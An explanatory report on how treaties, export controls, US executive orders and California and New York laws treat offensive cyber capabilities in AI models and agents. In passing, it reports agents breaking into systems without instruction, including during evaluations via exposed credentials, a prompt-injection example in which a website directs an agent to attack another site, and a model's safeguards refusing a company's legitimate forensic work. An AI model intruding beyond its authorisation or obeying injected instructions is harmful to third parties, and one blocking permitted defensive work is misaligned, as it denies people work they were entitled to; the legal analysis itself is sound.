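# How AI Law and Standards Treat Offensive Cyber Capabilities in General-Purpose Models and Agents

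## What offensive cyber capabilities are and how rules can reach them

Offensive cyber capability in an AI model is the ability to find, exploit or chain together weaknesses in computer systems. A briefing from the US House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes models that can identify previously unknown flaws, write working attack code for them and run complex operations with very little human input. This ability is useful both to software companies fixing their own products and to criminals breaking into systems. Since about 2023, governments, AI companies and standards bodies have been writing rules for models that have it. They started from older laws on hacking and hacking tools, whose drafters had human hackers in mind.

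### Flaws, exploits and permission

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a computer system do what its owner does not want. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions, many of which cover weak procedures and controls as well as faulty code. Under those definitions, a leaked password that still works is a vulnerability, just as a programming error is. An exploit is a tool, such as a piece of software, that uses a vulnerability to attack a system, according to Brooklyn College's *Information Security*, a list of definitions for students. A patch removes or reduces the vulnerability.

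Suppose two people read the code of the same photo viewer and notice that a damaged picture file would let an outsider take control of the computer. Each builds such a file to make sure. Their work looks the same until one sends the file to the company that makes the viewer, while the other keeps it to break into someone's computer.

Even an honest finder has reason to build a working exploit, because it is the best proof that a flaw is real, and software maintainers badly need such proof. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how people began sending cURL, a networking tool on billions of devices, AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. The share of valid reports fell from a long-term 15% to 5% in 2025, and the project stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports.

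A penetration test is an attack that the system's owner has agreed to. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* includes a definition in which evaluators mimic real attacks with "the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers", often on live systems. EPFL, a Swiss technical university, calls it an "authorized simulated cyberattack". The target computer responds the same way whether or not the owner has consented, so a model that refuses to write exploits will also refuse authorized testers, and one that helps everyone who claims permission will also help attackers who lie.

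Both errors have already happened. In November 2026 the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers were using agent software "originally designed for red teaming" (simulated attacks that test a defence), as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Happe and colleagues describe the opposite error. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face wanted to use an Anthropic model for the forensic work. The model's safeguards blocked the request, so the company instead used a model whose weights anyone can download.

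This makes the capability dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. (In export law, the term means useful for both civil and military ends.) There is now some evidence on how the two uses balance. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at finding flaws than publicly available models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The firms with access disclosed more than twice as many vulnerabilities as before, and they fixed reported flaws just as quickly. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4%.

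Mosk's result is good news for defenders who have plenty of money and get the model first. The firms in Glasswing are among the largest in the world, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and outsiders could not get the model. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) gives a reason to expect less for other defenders. The strongest capabilities need a great deal of computing for each run, and a defender has to pay to search all its systems, while an attacker can pay to search only one part of them. Mosk's result doesn't refute this, since it concerns a period when the defenders had the better model.

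### Models, agents and the bodies that answer for them

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. The EU AI Act of 2024, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines it in roughly these terms and excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This generality complicates efforts to regulate hacking tools as a class. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to hack. According to Mosk, the skill emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, so a developer that tries to improve a model's programming may also improve its hacking.

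*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines agents as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information and carry out actions autonomously in service of a goal. The guide uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most other documents use AI. An agent usually consists of at least one model and some "scaffolding", ordinary software that gives the model tools such as a browser or a command line. It may also contain other agents. EU law has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission considers them covered by the AI Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model.

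Happe and colleagues argue that agents differ from the tools testers have used for decades because three limits have loosened at once. Nobody can predict an agent's actions exactly, nobody can fix the extent of its effects beforehand, and almost anybody can use one. Each of these changes has a precedent. Metasploit, a well-known toolkit of exploits, brought in many new users long ago, but its exploits were curated and its operator picked the target, and those limits made up for the wider access. They argue that agents have no such limit left. This seems a little too strong, because an agent without a route to the outside world can't do much to it, however capable the model, though somebody has to check that the route is really closed.

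Legal duties have to fall on a person or organisation. A developer trains a model and makes it available. The AI Act calls the developer a "provider", a term that also covers a body that has someone else develop a model and then markets it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, so a company that tests its own agent is both developer and deployer. A person who runs an agent purely as a private hobby is not a deployer under the Act, but criminal law applies if they use it to break into a neighbour's network. "Operator" is the least precise of these terms. In the Act it covers importers and distributors as well as providers and deployers, while in most discussions of agents it means the developer or the deployer, whichever has duties for the system.

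### Securing AI and attacking with AI

"AI cybersecurity" can mean protecting AI systems from attack or countering attacks that use AI, and laws and standards often use one term for both. NIST's preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile distinguishes three overlapping areas of work: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. A draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that NIST (2026) released in November belongs to the first area. Rules on offensive cyber capability address attacks that use AI, but they also affect defenders who need the same capability.

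A footnote in the guide by NIST, NSA and CISA distinguishes what the agencies call control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to.

Prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, involves both subjects. Happe and colleagues give the example of a website with text that makes a visiting agent attack a different website. The weakness is in the agent, so the remedy is to secure the AI, but the attack harms a third party. The guide treats the agent's action as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction, and therefore does not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. A reporting duty that copied this definition would cover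 an agent that attacked a website on its own but could miss one that had been hijacked, even though the harm to the website's owner would be the same.

### Four kinds of rule

Rules on offensive cyber capabilities can govern what a model can do, who may access it, what people do with it, and what records its developer or deployer must keep.

A capability rule applies before anyone has done harm. One example is the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which the US President signed on June 2. The order directs officials to build a classified test of cyber capabilities and decide at what point a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The scheme is voluntary and creates no licensing requirement.

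A rule of this kind needs a measurement, but an agent is hard to measure because people can swap its model or its scaffolding, the software around the model. Happe and colleagues mention cochise, a research agent for penetration testing, whose reported success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with a newer generation of models. A regulator would have learned very little from testing its scaffolding alone. Testing only the model could underestimate what an agent can do, since new scaffolding may soon get more out of the same model. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, also found no widely accepted criteria for assessing the offensive or defensive capabilities of generative AI.

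Access rules decide who may have the model. Companies can make these rules as well as governments. Anthropic chose the firms in Project Glasswing, and its general terms bar companies under Chinese or Russian control from all its models. Mosk compares the effect to that of an export control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that someone else can revoke it, so access rules also make those who depend on such a model politically vulnerable.

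Access controls used to be more effective because attackers also needed skill. A stolen exploit kit was of limited use to a thief who couldn't operate it. An agent supplies the skill, so each leak matters more. In its November 2026 warning, the NCSC named cheap open models and illegal resellers of access among the causes of the rise in attacks. Even tighter access controls would not stop an agent from doing something a vetted customer never intended, because vetting only examines the customer's intentions. This can happen even to the people who run security evaluations, whom access rules let in. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during such evaluations, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

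Conduct rules are the oldest of the four. Computer-intrusion law forbids entering a system without authorisation, whatever the tool. Executive Order 14409 also contains a conduct rule. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, and it expressly includes "employing AI agents" to access data for a criminal purpose.

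This works well against a criminal who sends an agent to steal, but badly when nobody meant the break-in to happen. A prosecutor must typically prove both a wrongful act and a guilty mind, and *Operational Agency* (2026) observes that an AI system can perform the act, such as accessing a protected computer, but cannot have a guilty mind. Happe and colleagues take one answer from the law on principals and their agents, under which a user who delegates a task stays responsible for whatever was foreseeable. They are less sure about the maker of the tool. If the maker builds in the best safeguards available at the time, and a customer then plugs in a later model that gets around them in a way nobody could have anticipated, they say that blaming the maker would impose the duty retroactively.

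Fewer agent behaviors are now impossible to anticipate. In their guide, NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to design their controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The guide is voluntary and no court has to follow it, but developers whose agents do this will find it harder after October 2026 than before to claim that they could not have foreseen it.

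A documentation rule requires an organization to make and keep records. Under the AI Act, for instance, providers of high-risk systems must ensure that those systems record logs, and must register the systems in an EU database. When a human tests a system, a log shows the commands used, and the tester can explain the choices behind them. An agent can also explain its choices, but Happe and colleagues warn that a language model may invent its reasons afterward. A second run may not reproduce the first. The log is still useful because it shows what happened, even when nobody can establish why.

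Inventories have a different problem because agents can create other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that investigators can trace the responsible person through such a chain only if every agent in it is registered from the moment of its creation. That rule would be demanding, since a list that a company updates once a quarter will miss an agent that existed for only ten minutes, which may be long enough to break into a system.

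### From tool controls to the events of 2026

The four kinds of rule arrived at different times. Rules on conduct came first, and the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) gives November 23, 2001 as the date that treaty opened for signature. Controls on tools followed in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement between states, began to cover intrusion software. In 2023, US law began to define dangerous models partly by what they could do in cyberspace. Duties to assess a model came next, and the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025.

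Most of this was in place, at least on paper, before a model could do what Mythos Preview did in April 2026. The executive order followed in June, the break-ins during evaluations happened over the summer, and the guide on agents that act without instruction came out in October. In December the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models had changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

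## Controls on hacking tools, 2001 to 2022, and whether they cover AI models

Before AI models could hack, governments had found two ways to restrict hacking tools without denying them to defenders. A criminal treaty based its restrictions on a tool's main purpose and its owner's intent. Export controls covered the systems that produce and deliver exploits, but not the exploits themselves. Either approach can cover an agent that a company builds and sells for breaking into computers, but neither fits a general-purpose model.

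### Article 6 of the Budapest Convention

Most offences in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, the 2001 treaty also known as the Budapest Convention, concern conduct such as entering a system without permission. Article 6, on the misuse of devices, can apply before any such conduct occurs. States that join must make it a crime to produce, sell, import or distribute a device, including a computer program, "designed or adapted primarily" for the treaty's hacking offences. They must do the same for passwords and access codes. Possession can also be a crime. In each case, the person must act intentionally and without right, and must intend the item to be used for such an offence.

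The article's second paragraph exempts people with a lawful purpose, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. A penetration tester under contract can therefore lawfully own the same exploit kit as a thief. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters had considered covering only devices made exclusively for crime, but prosecutors could rarely have proved that. They had also considered covering every device, but liability would then have depended entirely on intent. They expected their compromise to exclude most dual-use devices.

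Article 6 also leaves out general-purpose models. A model that writes exploits for one customer and payroll software for another is not primarily for hacking, so its developer commits no offence by releasing it, even knowing that some users will misuse it. The word "adapted" can bring a modified model within the article. Someone who retrains an open model to attack banks and advertises it to criminals has adapted it for that purpose, and the advertisement will help to prove intent.

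### What the Wassenaar entries control

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some forty states on which weapons and dual-use goods to place under export controls. The lists take effect in a member state only when that state writes them into its export law. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the lists. According to Just Security, an online forum on law and security, the drafters wanted to curb exports of surveillance products such as FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police agencies.

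The term covers software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also either take or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that it runs instructions supplied from outside. Many working exploits meet this definition.

The entries control the hardware and software for generating, delivering and directing such exploits, but not the exploits themselves, apparently so that researchers could go on exchanging samples of malicious code. They also control technical information ("technology" in export law) for developing intrusion software or the systems around it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, confirms in its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) that secret information on how to develop an exploit can be controlled,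 even though a secret, working exploit is not a controlled cybersecurity item.

### The dispute of 2015

The EU had adopted the entries by the end of 2014. In May 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), and received almost 300 comments. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that its language was overbroad and vague and would harm American defenders. The draft covered systems for the "operation" of intrusion software or for "communication with" it, and a laboratory that runs captured malware to study it both operates the malware and communicates with it.

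The information entry worried researchers most. SecurityWeek reported that people often send reports of flaws to anonymous addresses that companies set up for this purpose, so they can't know who will read them. If a foreign employee opens the message, the sender may have exported controlled technology without leaving the country. Companies also feared that they could not warn their own foreign offices about an attack in time. Learn Export Compliance, a trade-law site, lists penetration-testing products and self-updating antivirus programs among the tools that industry thought the draft would cover. The bureau published 32 answers to common questions, but these drew more objections. In 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to industry representatives that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls and would seek to renegotiate them.

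Access Now, a digital rights group, compared the entries with the technical documents of existing products and found them narrowly tailored to tools whose only purpose was to support surveillance. That may well have been true of those products, but exporters have to follow the text, and the text on technology for developing exploits also described information that honest researchers routinely share. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) observes that the controls implicitly concerned vulnerabilities and exploits, which had been unregulated until then.

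The members changed the text in December 2017. "Command and control" replaced the looser wording about operation and communication, and a new note excluded products that only deliver basic software updates. The most important change was another note, quoted in The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017), under which the information entries "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'". Both exemptions apply only if the recipient is responsible for "conducting or coordinating remediation", that is, for fixing the flaw or dealing with the attack.

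Officials had defined attack tools by their function, so the definition also covered defenders' work. The American rule came eight years after the first Wassenaar decision. The eventual fix depends on the sender knowing who the recipient is and what the recipient will do. Two researchers exchanging messages about a bug usually have this information, but a company whose model answers millions of strangers usually can't get it.

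### The American rule of 2021 and the European regulation

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) put the revised entries into US law. Entry 4A005 covers hardware, 4D004 covers software, and 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software. Exporting any of these requires a licence in principle, but the rule's Authorized Cybersecurity Exports exception removes that requirement for most sales.

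Under the exception, a Texas company that sells software for delivering exploits can sell to a private testing firm in Brazil or a ministry in France without applying for a license. The exception does not cover sales to Iran, North Korea or a Chinese ministry. It covers sales to a private company in China only if the company is a US subsidiary, a bank, an insurer or a health institution, or if the sale serves vulnerability disclosure or incident response. No customer in any country qualifies if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the software on other people's systems without their permission. This last condition is much the same as the test in Article 6.

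The 2021 rule drew only 12 comments, which suggests that the renegotiation had satisfied most critics. Some commenters still thought the exemptions too narrow, because researchers also share information about flaws that nobody is fixing yet. The bureau declined to widen the exemptions in the final rule (Federal Register, 2022), replying that much of what the commenters described, such as naming products with flaws or describing attackers' techniques, had never needed a licence. It also kept the requirement to check whether a recipient is acting for a government of concern.

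The control list in the EU's Regulation 2021/821, which applied from September 2021, contains the same intrusion-software entries. Article 5 adds a rule for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", meaning dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. An exporter needs authorisation if the authorities warn it that such an item may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, and it must notify them if its own checks reveal such a use. The rule could cover an agent built to break into dissidents' phones, but not one built to shut down a power station, because that isn't surveillance. The regulation also counts making software available electronically to people outside the EU as an export. This clearly covers downloads, but it is less clear whether it covers software that stays on a European server.

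### Is a general-purpose model "specially designed" for intrusion?

Entry 4D004 covers software that someone has "specially designed or modified" to produce intrusion software, deliver it to a target or direct it once it is there. A model that writes exploits generates intrusion software, so the argument is about whether it was "specially designed or modified" to do so.

Wassenaar does not define "specially designed". In US law, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, an item qualifies if development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding" the functions in the entry. Because the test concerns properties, a developer cannot avoid it merely by saying that it never intended the model to hack. But it can argue that the properties are not peculiar to hacking, since the abilities behind Mythos Preview's exploits also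 let it write ordinary programs. The US definition also excludes software that its maker developed as "a general purpose commodity or software". Under this wording, even a general-purpose model that hacks very well is very probably outside 4D004.

The case is weaker for a developer that trains a separate version of a model on exploitation, since the entry also covers software "modified" for the purpose. It is less clear whether the entry covers a version with fewer refusals. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for example, have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Removing safeguards changes what a model will do for a user more than what it can do, and the entry was not written with that difference in mind.

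A model's answers may be easier to control than the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says that some answers arguably count as technology, because US law defines technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, regardless of who or what produced the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* takes the same view and treats the company that runs the model as the exporter. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company would not automatically escape responsibility if a user tricked the model.

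Applied to hacking, though, this theory reproduces the oddity of the 2013 controls. A model that gives a foreign user a finished exploit without explanation has released nothing that the intrusion entries control. If it also explains how to develop such exploits, it may have released 4E001.c technology, unless the user is responsible for fixing the flaw. A maintainer may need that explanation to repair the software, while a criminal may want only the exploit.

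### Agents sold for exploitation

An agent can fit 4D004 much better. Suppose a company sells scaffolding that connects any language model to a set of tools, has the model write exploits for a chosen target, delivers them and directs the compromised machines. Its designers have deliberately given it every function in the entry. The bureau's guidance on older products supports this reading, since it describes much penetration-testing software as specially designed to deliver and direct intrusion software. The entry would apply to the scaffolding, even though the model inside is general-purpose.

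The practical effect is modest. Many such tools encrypt their traffic, and the encryption entries then take precedence over 4D004. Until 2022, a seller could have avoided the ban on exports for unauthorised hacking by adding encryption to the product. According to the Federal Register, the final rule closed this gap by adding the same ban to the encryption exception. Sellers can still export these tools to most private customers without a licence.

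A company can also keep its agent on servers in the United States rather than give customers a copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises that a tester who runs penetration-testing software from a US server against a client abroad exports nothing. The export regulations cover goods, software and technology but not services, so hacking itself falls under the US computer-crime statute. This advice was sensible for an individual consultant, but for a company that rents out agents over the internet, it means the controls apply mainly when a customer receives a copy.

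The definition of intrusion software leaves another gap. An agent that logs in with a leaked password needs no software that defeats a protective countermeasure, and most of the break-ins during evaluations in the summer of 2026 used basic methods like this. A product that only tried stolen passwords would probably fall outside 4D004. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention would fit this case better because it expressly names passwords.

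### Published weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. US export regulations do not apply to software and technology that are "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Openly released weights therefore fall outside the controls, even if the model was specially designed for intrusion. Wassenaar and the EU have a similar exemption for software in the public domain.

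The exemption protects open research, but it also gives developers an odd incentive to publish their weights. A developer may need a licence to send controlled, unpublished weights to one company in China but needs none to post the same weights for the whole world. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control after releasing weights and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

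One American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, did require licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, as well as advanced chips. The Commerce Department published it on January 15, 2025, and GAO gives May 15, 2025 as its main compliance date. Its entry for weights, 4E091, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained that open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

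This measured training effort and took no account of what a model could do to a computer system. A small model built for hacking would not have needed a licence, while a very large one would have, even if its training data contained no exploits. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule. It announced the rescission on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, but the text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

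### The licence letter of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export law again, this time because of what particular models could do. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered any transfer of Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

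The Commerce Department cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on the risk that items will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It did not rely on the intrusion-software entries. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated remote access as an export. Three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, suggest that remote access is not an export, and industry had relied on them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the bureau power over remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

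Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, though he doubted that remote use was an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after the letter's text came out, is more sceptical. Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it is a "release", meaning that it reveals the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers but never its weights or code. The government's best reply is that a rival can use distillation, which means collecting enough of a model's answers to train a copy. But a skilled engineer can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations still don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much easier, but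 on the existing texts the case against the letter looks stronger.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exemption for published software, because so many people had access to Fable. That defence seems weak, since the public could use the software but did not receive the software itself.

The factual dispute resembled the one in 2015. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the alleged bypass of Fable's safeguards consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and "fix any software flaws". According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, described it as making a cyber weapon operable. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a model has to find a flaw before anyone can repair or exploit it. The 2017 exemptions address this overlap by depending on who receives the information, but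 the June letter had no such exemption.

On June 26 the department let selected organisations have Mythos 5 without a licence, after evaluating what it called "diversion risks", Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On June 30 it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada had meanwhile sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers. In July the head of the bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the measure and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

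### Export law in late 2026

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed entry 4E091, the old entry for model weights. The US control list now has no entry for model weights as such, and none that covers models based on their ability to hack. Unpublished weights can still need a licence because of their destination or end user, and the Commerce Department can send another company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

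The November rule controls computing power instead. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau's reasons include cyber-espionage and "targeted cyber-disruption". The rule avoids the legal difficulty of the June letter because sending a chip across a border is an export on any reading, and remote access matters only as the chip's intended use. But the rule does not stop a foreign customer from using an American model on an American server.

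Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead publish a temporary list entry with technical thresholds, so that all developers would know which models concern the government. Such an entry would need a way to measure hacking ability, which the Diffusion Rule did not attempt to provide. It might also face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme without waiting for that question to be settled.

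## How US law came to define a dangerous cyber capability, 2023 to 2025

Export law covers tools based on what their makers designed them to do, which leaves out most general-purpose models. From October 2023, American lawmakers tried defining a dangerous model by what it could do or the harm it could cause, and every version of the definition included hacking. The definition appeared first in a presidential order, then in a California bill that the governor vetoed, and then in laws in California and New York. It became narrower over that period. The order covered models that could enable people to carry out attacks, while the two state laws, on their most natural reading, cover only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

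Suppose a criminal has a model write an exploit for a power company's software, then breaks in himself and causes $1.2 billion in damage. Now suppose a user gives an agent an ordinary job and leaves it running overnight. Nobody tells it to attack anything, but it breaks into the same company and does the same damage. The model needs much the same skill in both cases.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that works in many contexts and performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of its three examples of such a risk is "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many kinds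 of targets. The other two are helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction and evading human control through deception.

A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so Claude Mythos 5 and the more heavily safeguarded Claude Fable 5 would both have qualified.

The word "enabling" means the order's definition covers the criminal's model. He might argue that the model did no "discovery" because he already knew of the flaw, but the order introduces its examples with "such as", so a model that only wrote exploits could still meet the general test. The stray agent's attack would also be good evidence of the capability. But neither attack would have created a new duty for the developer, because the order concerned information about models and did not regulate attacks.

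The order required the Secretary of Commerce to collect that information under the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's role in national defence. Companies developing potential dual-use foundation models had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to include the results of any they had run on certain subjects, including "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits", so a company that had not tested for hacking had no such results to report.

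Who had to report depended on separate technical conditions, not on the definition. The Commerce Department was to set those conditions, and until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The drafters evidently saw that a small specialised model could be dangerous in biology, but they set no lower threshold for a model trained mainly on exploits.

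Another provision of the order used computing power as a proxy for hacking ability. It directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with capabilities useful for malicious hacking. Until the department determined which models had such capabilities, the order counted any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a very large computing cluster. Like the later AI Diffusion Rule, this test did not measure what a model could do.

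In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that companies would have reported every quarter and answered the bureau's follow-up questions. The reports would have covered development work, cybersecurity measures and red-team results, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession*.

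President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, after less than fifteen months in force (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The Defense Production Act remained, but the instruction to use it for this purpose ended with the order.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California had meanwhile tried to go further with Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024. The bill's test was originally whether a model had a "hazardous capability". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, this meant that the model could be used to enable certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", including at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The test is sensible, but its result depends on the attacker, because a model might help produce an exploit that a beginner could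 never have written but an intelligence service could have written in an afternoon.

The final bill dropped that comparison and defined "critical harm" as harm that a model causes or "materially enables". In the text archived by AGORA, a collection of AI laws, the cyber clause required mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The model also had to be "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" the attack.

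Both imagined attacks fit the definition. The agent conducted one, and the criminal's model gave him a finished program, which is more useful than a set of directions. The program seems to count as "instructions for conducting" an attack because a program is literally a list of instructions, though a defence lawyer could argue otherwise.

The infrastructure clause would not have applied if the victim had been a chain of clothes shops. A separate clause covered a model that acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. That clause would have covered the agent but probably not the criminal's model, though the bill also had a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so harm from an exploit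 already posted on a public website would not have counted.

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and to some expensive modified versions of them. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The federal order had asked companies for information, but this bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

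Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected to the bill applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not object to the cyber clause.

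Newsom's objection that small models can be as dangerous as large ones implies that a better bill would cover more developers, but he also thought this one required too much of those it did cover. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

### How SB 53 lost the word "assist"

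After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the group's June 2025 report. The July draft of the bill listed several "dangerous capabilities", including the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 16 analysis, *SB 53* (2025). This wording plainly covered both an agent that carries out an attack itself and a model that helps a criminal do so.

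By early September, the bill no longer included the words "or assist". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 11 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), explains that amendments had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, including one that merged "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk". It gives no separate reason for removing assistance with cyberattacks.

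The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. A disaster means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. In that incident the model must be doing one of the following:

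- "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The oversight phrase applies to the "conduct", and a cyberattack is one kind listed. The weapons clause expressly covers assistance, so the drafters knew how to write such a rule. They also wrote one for cyberattacks but removed it, which courts often take as a sign that the legislature did not want it. The criminal's model therefore very probably falls outside the definition, however much damage he does with the exploit.

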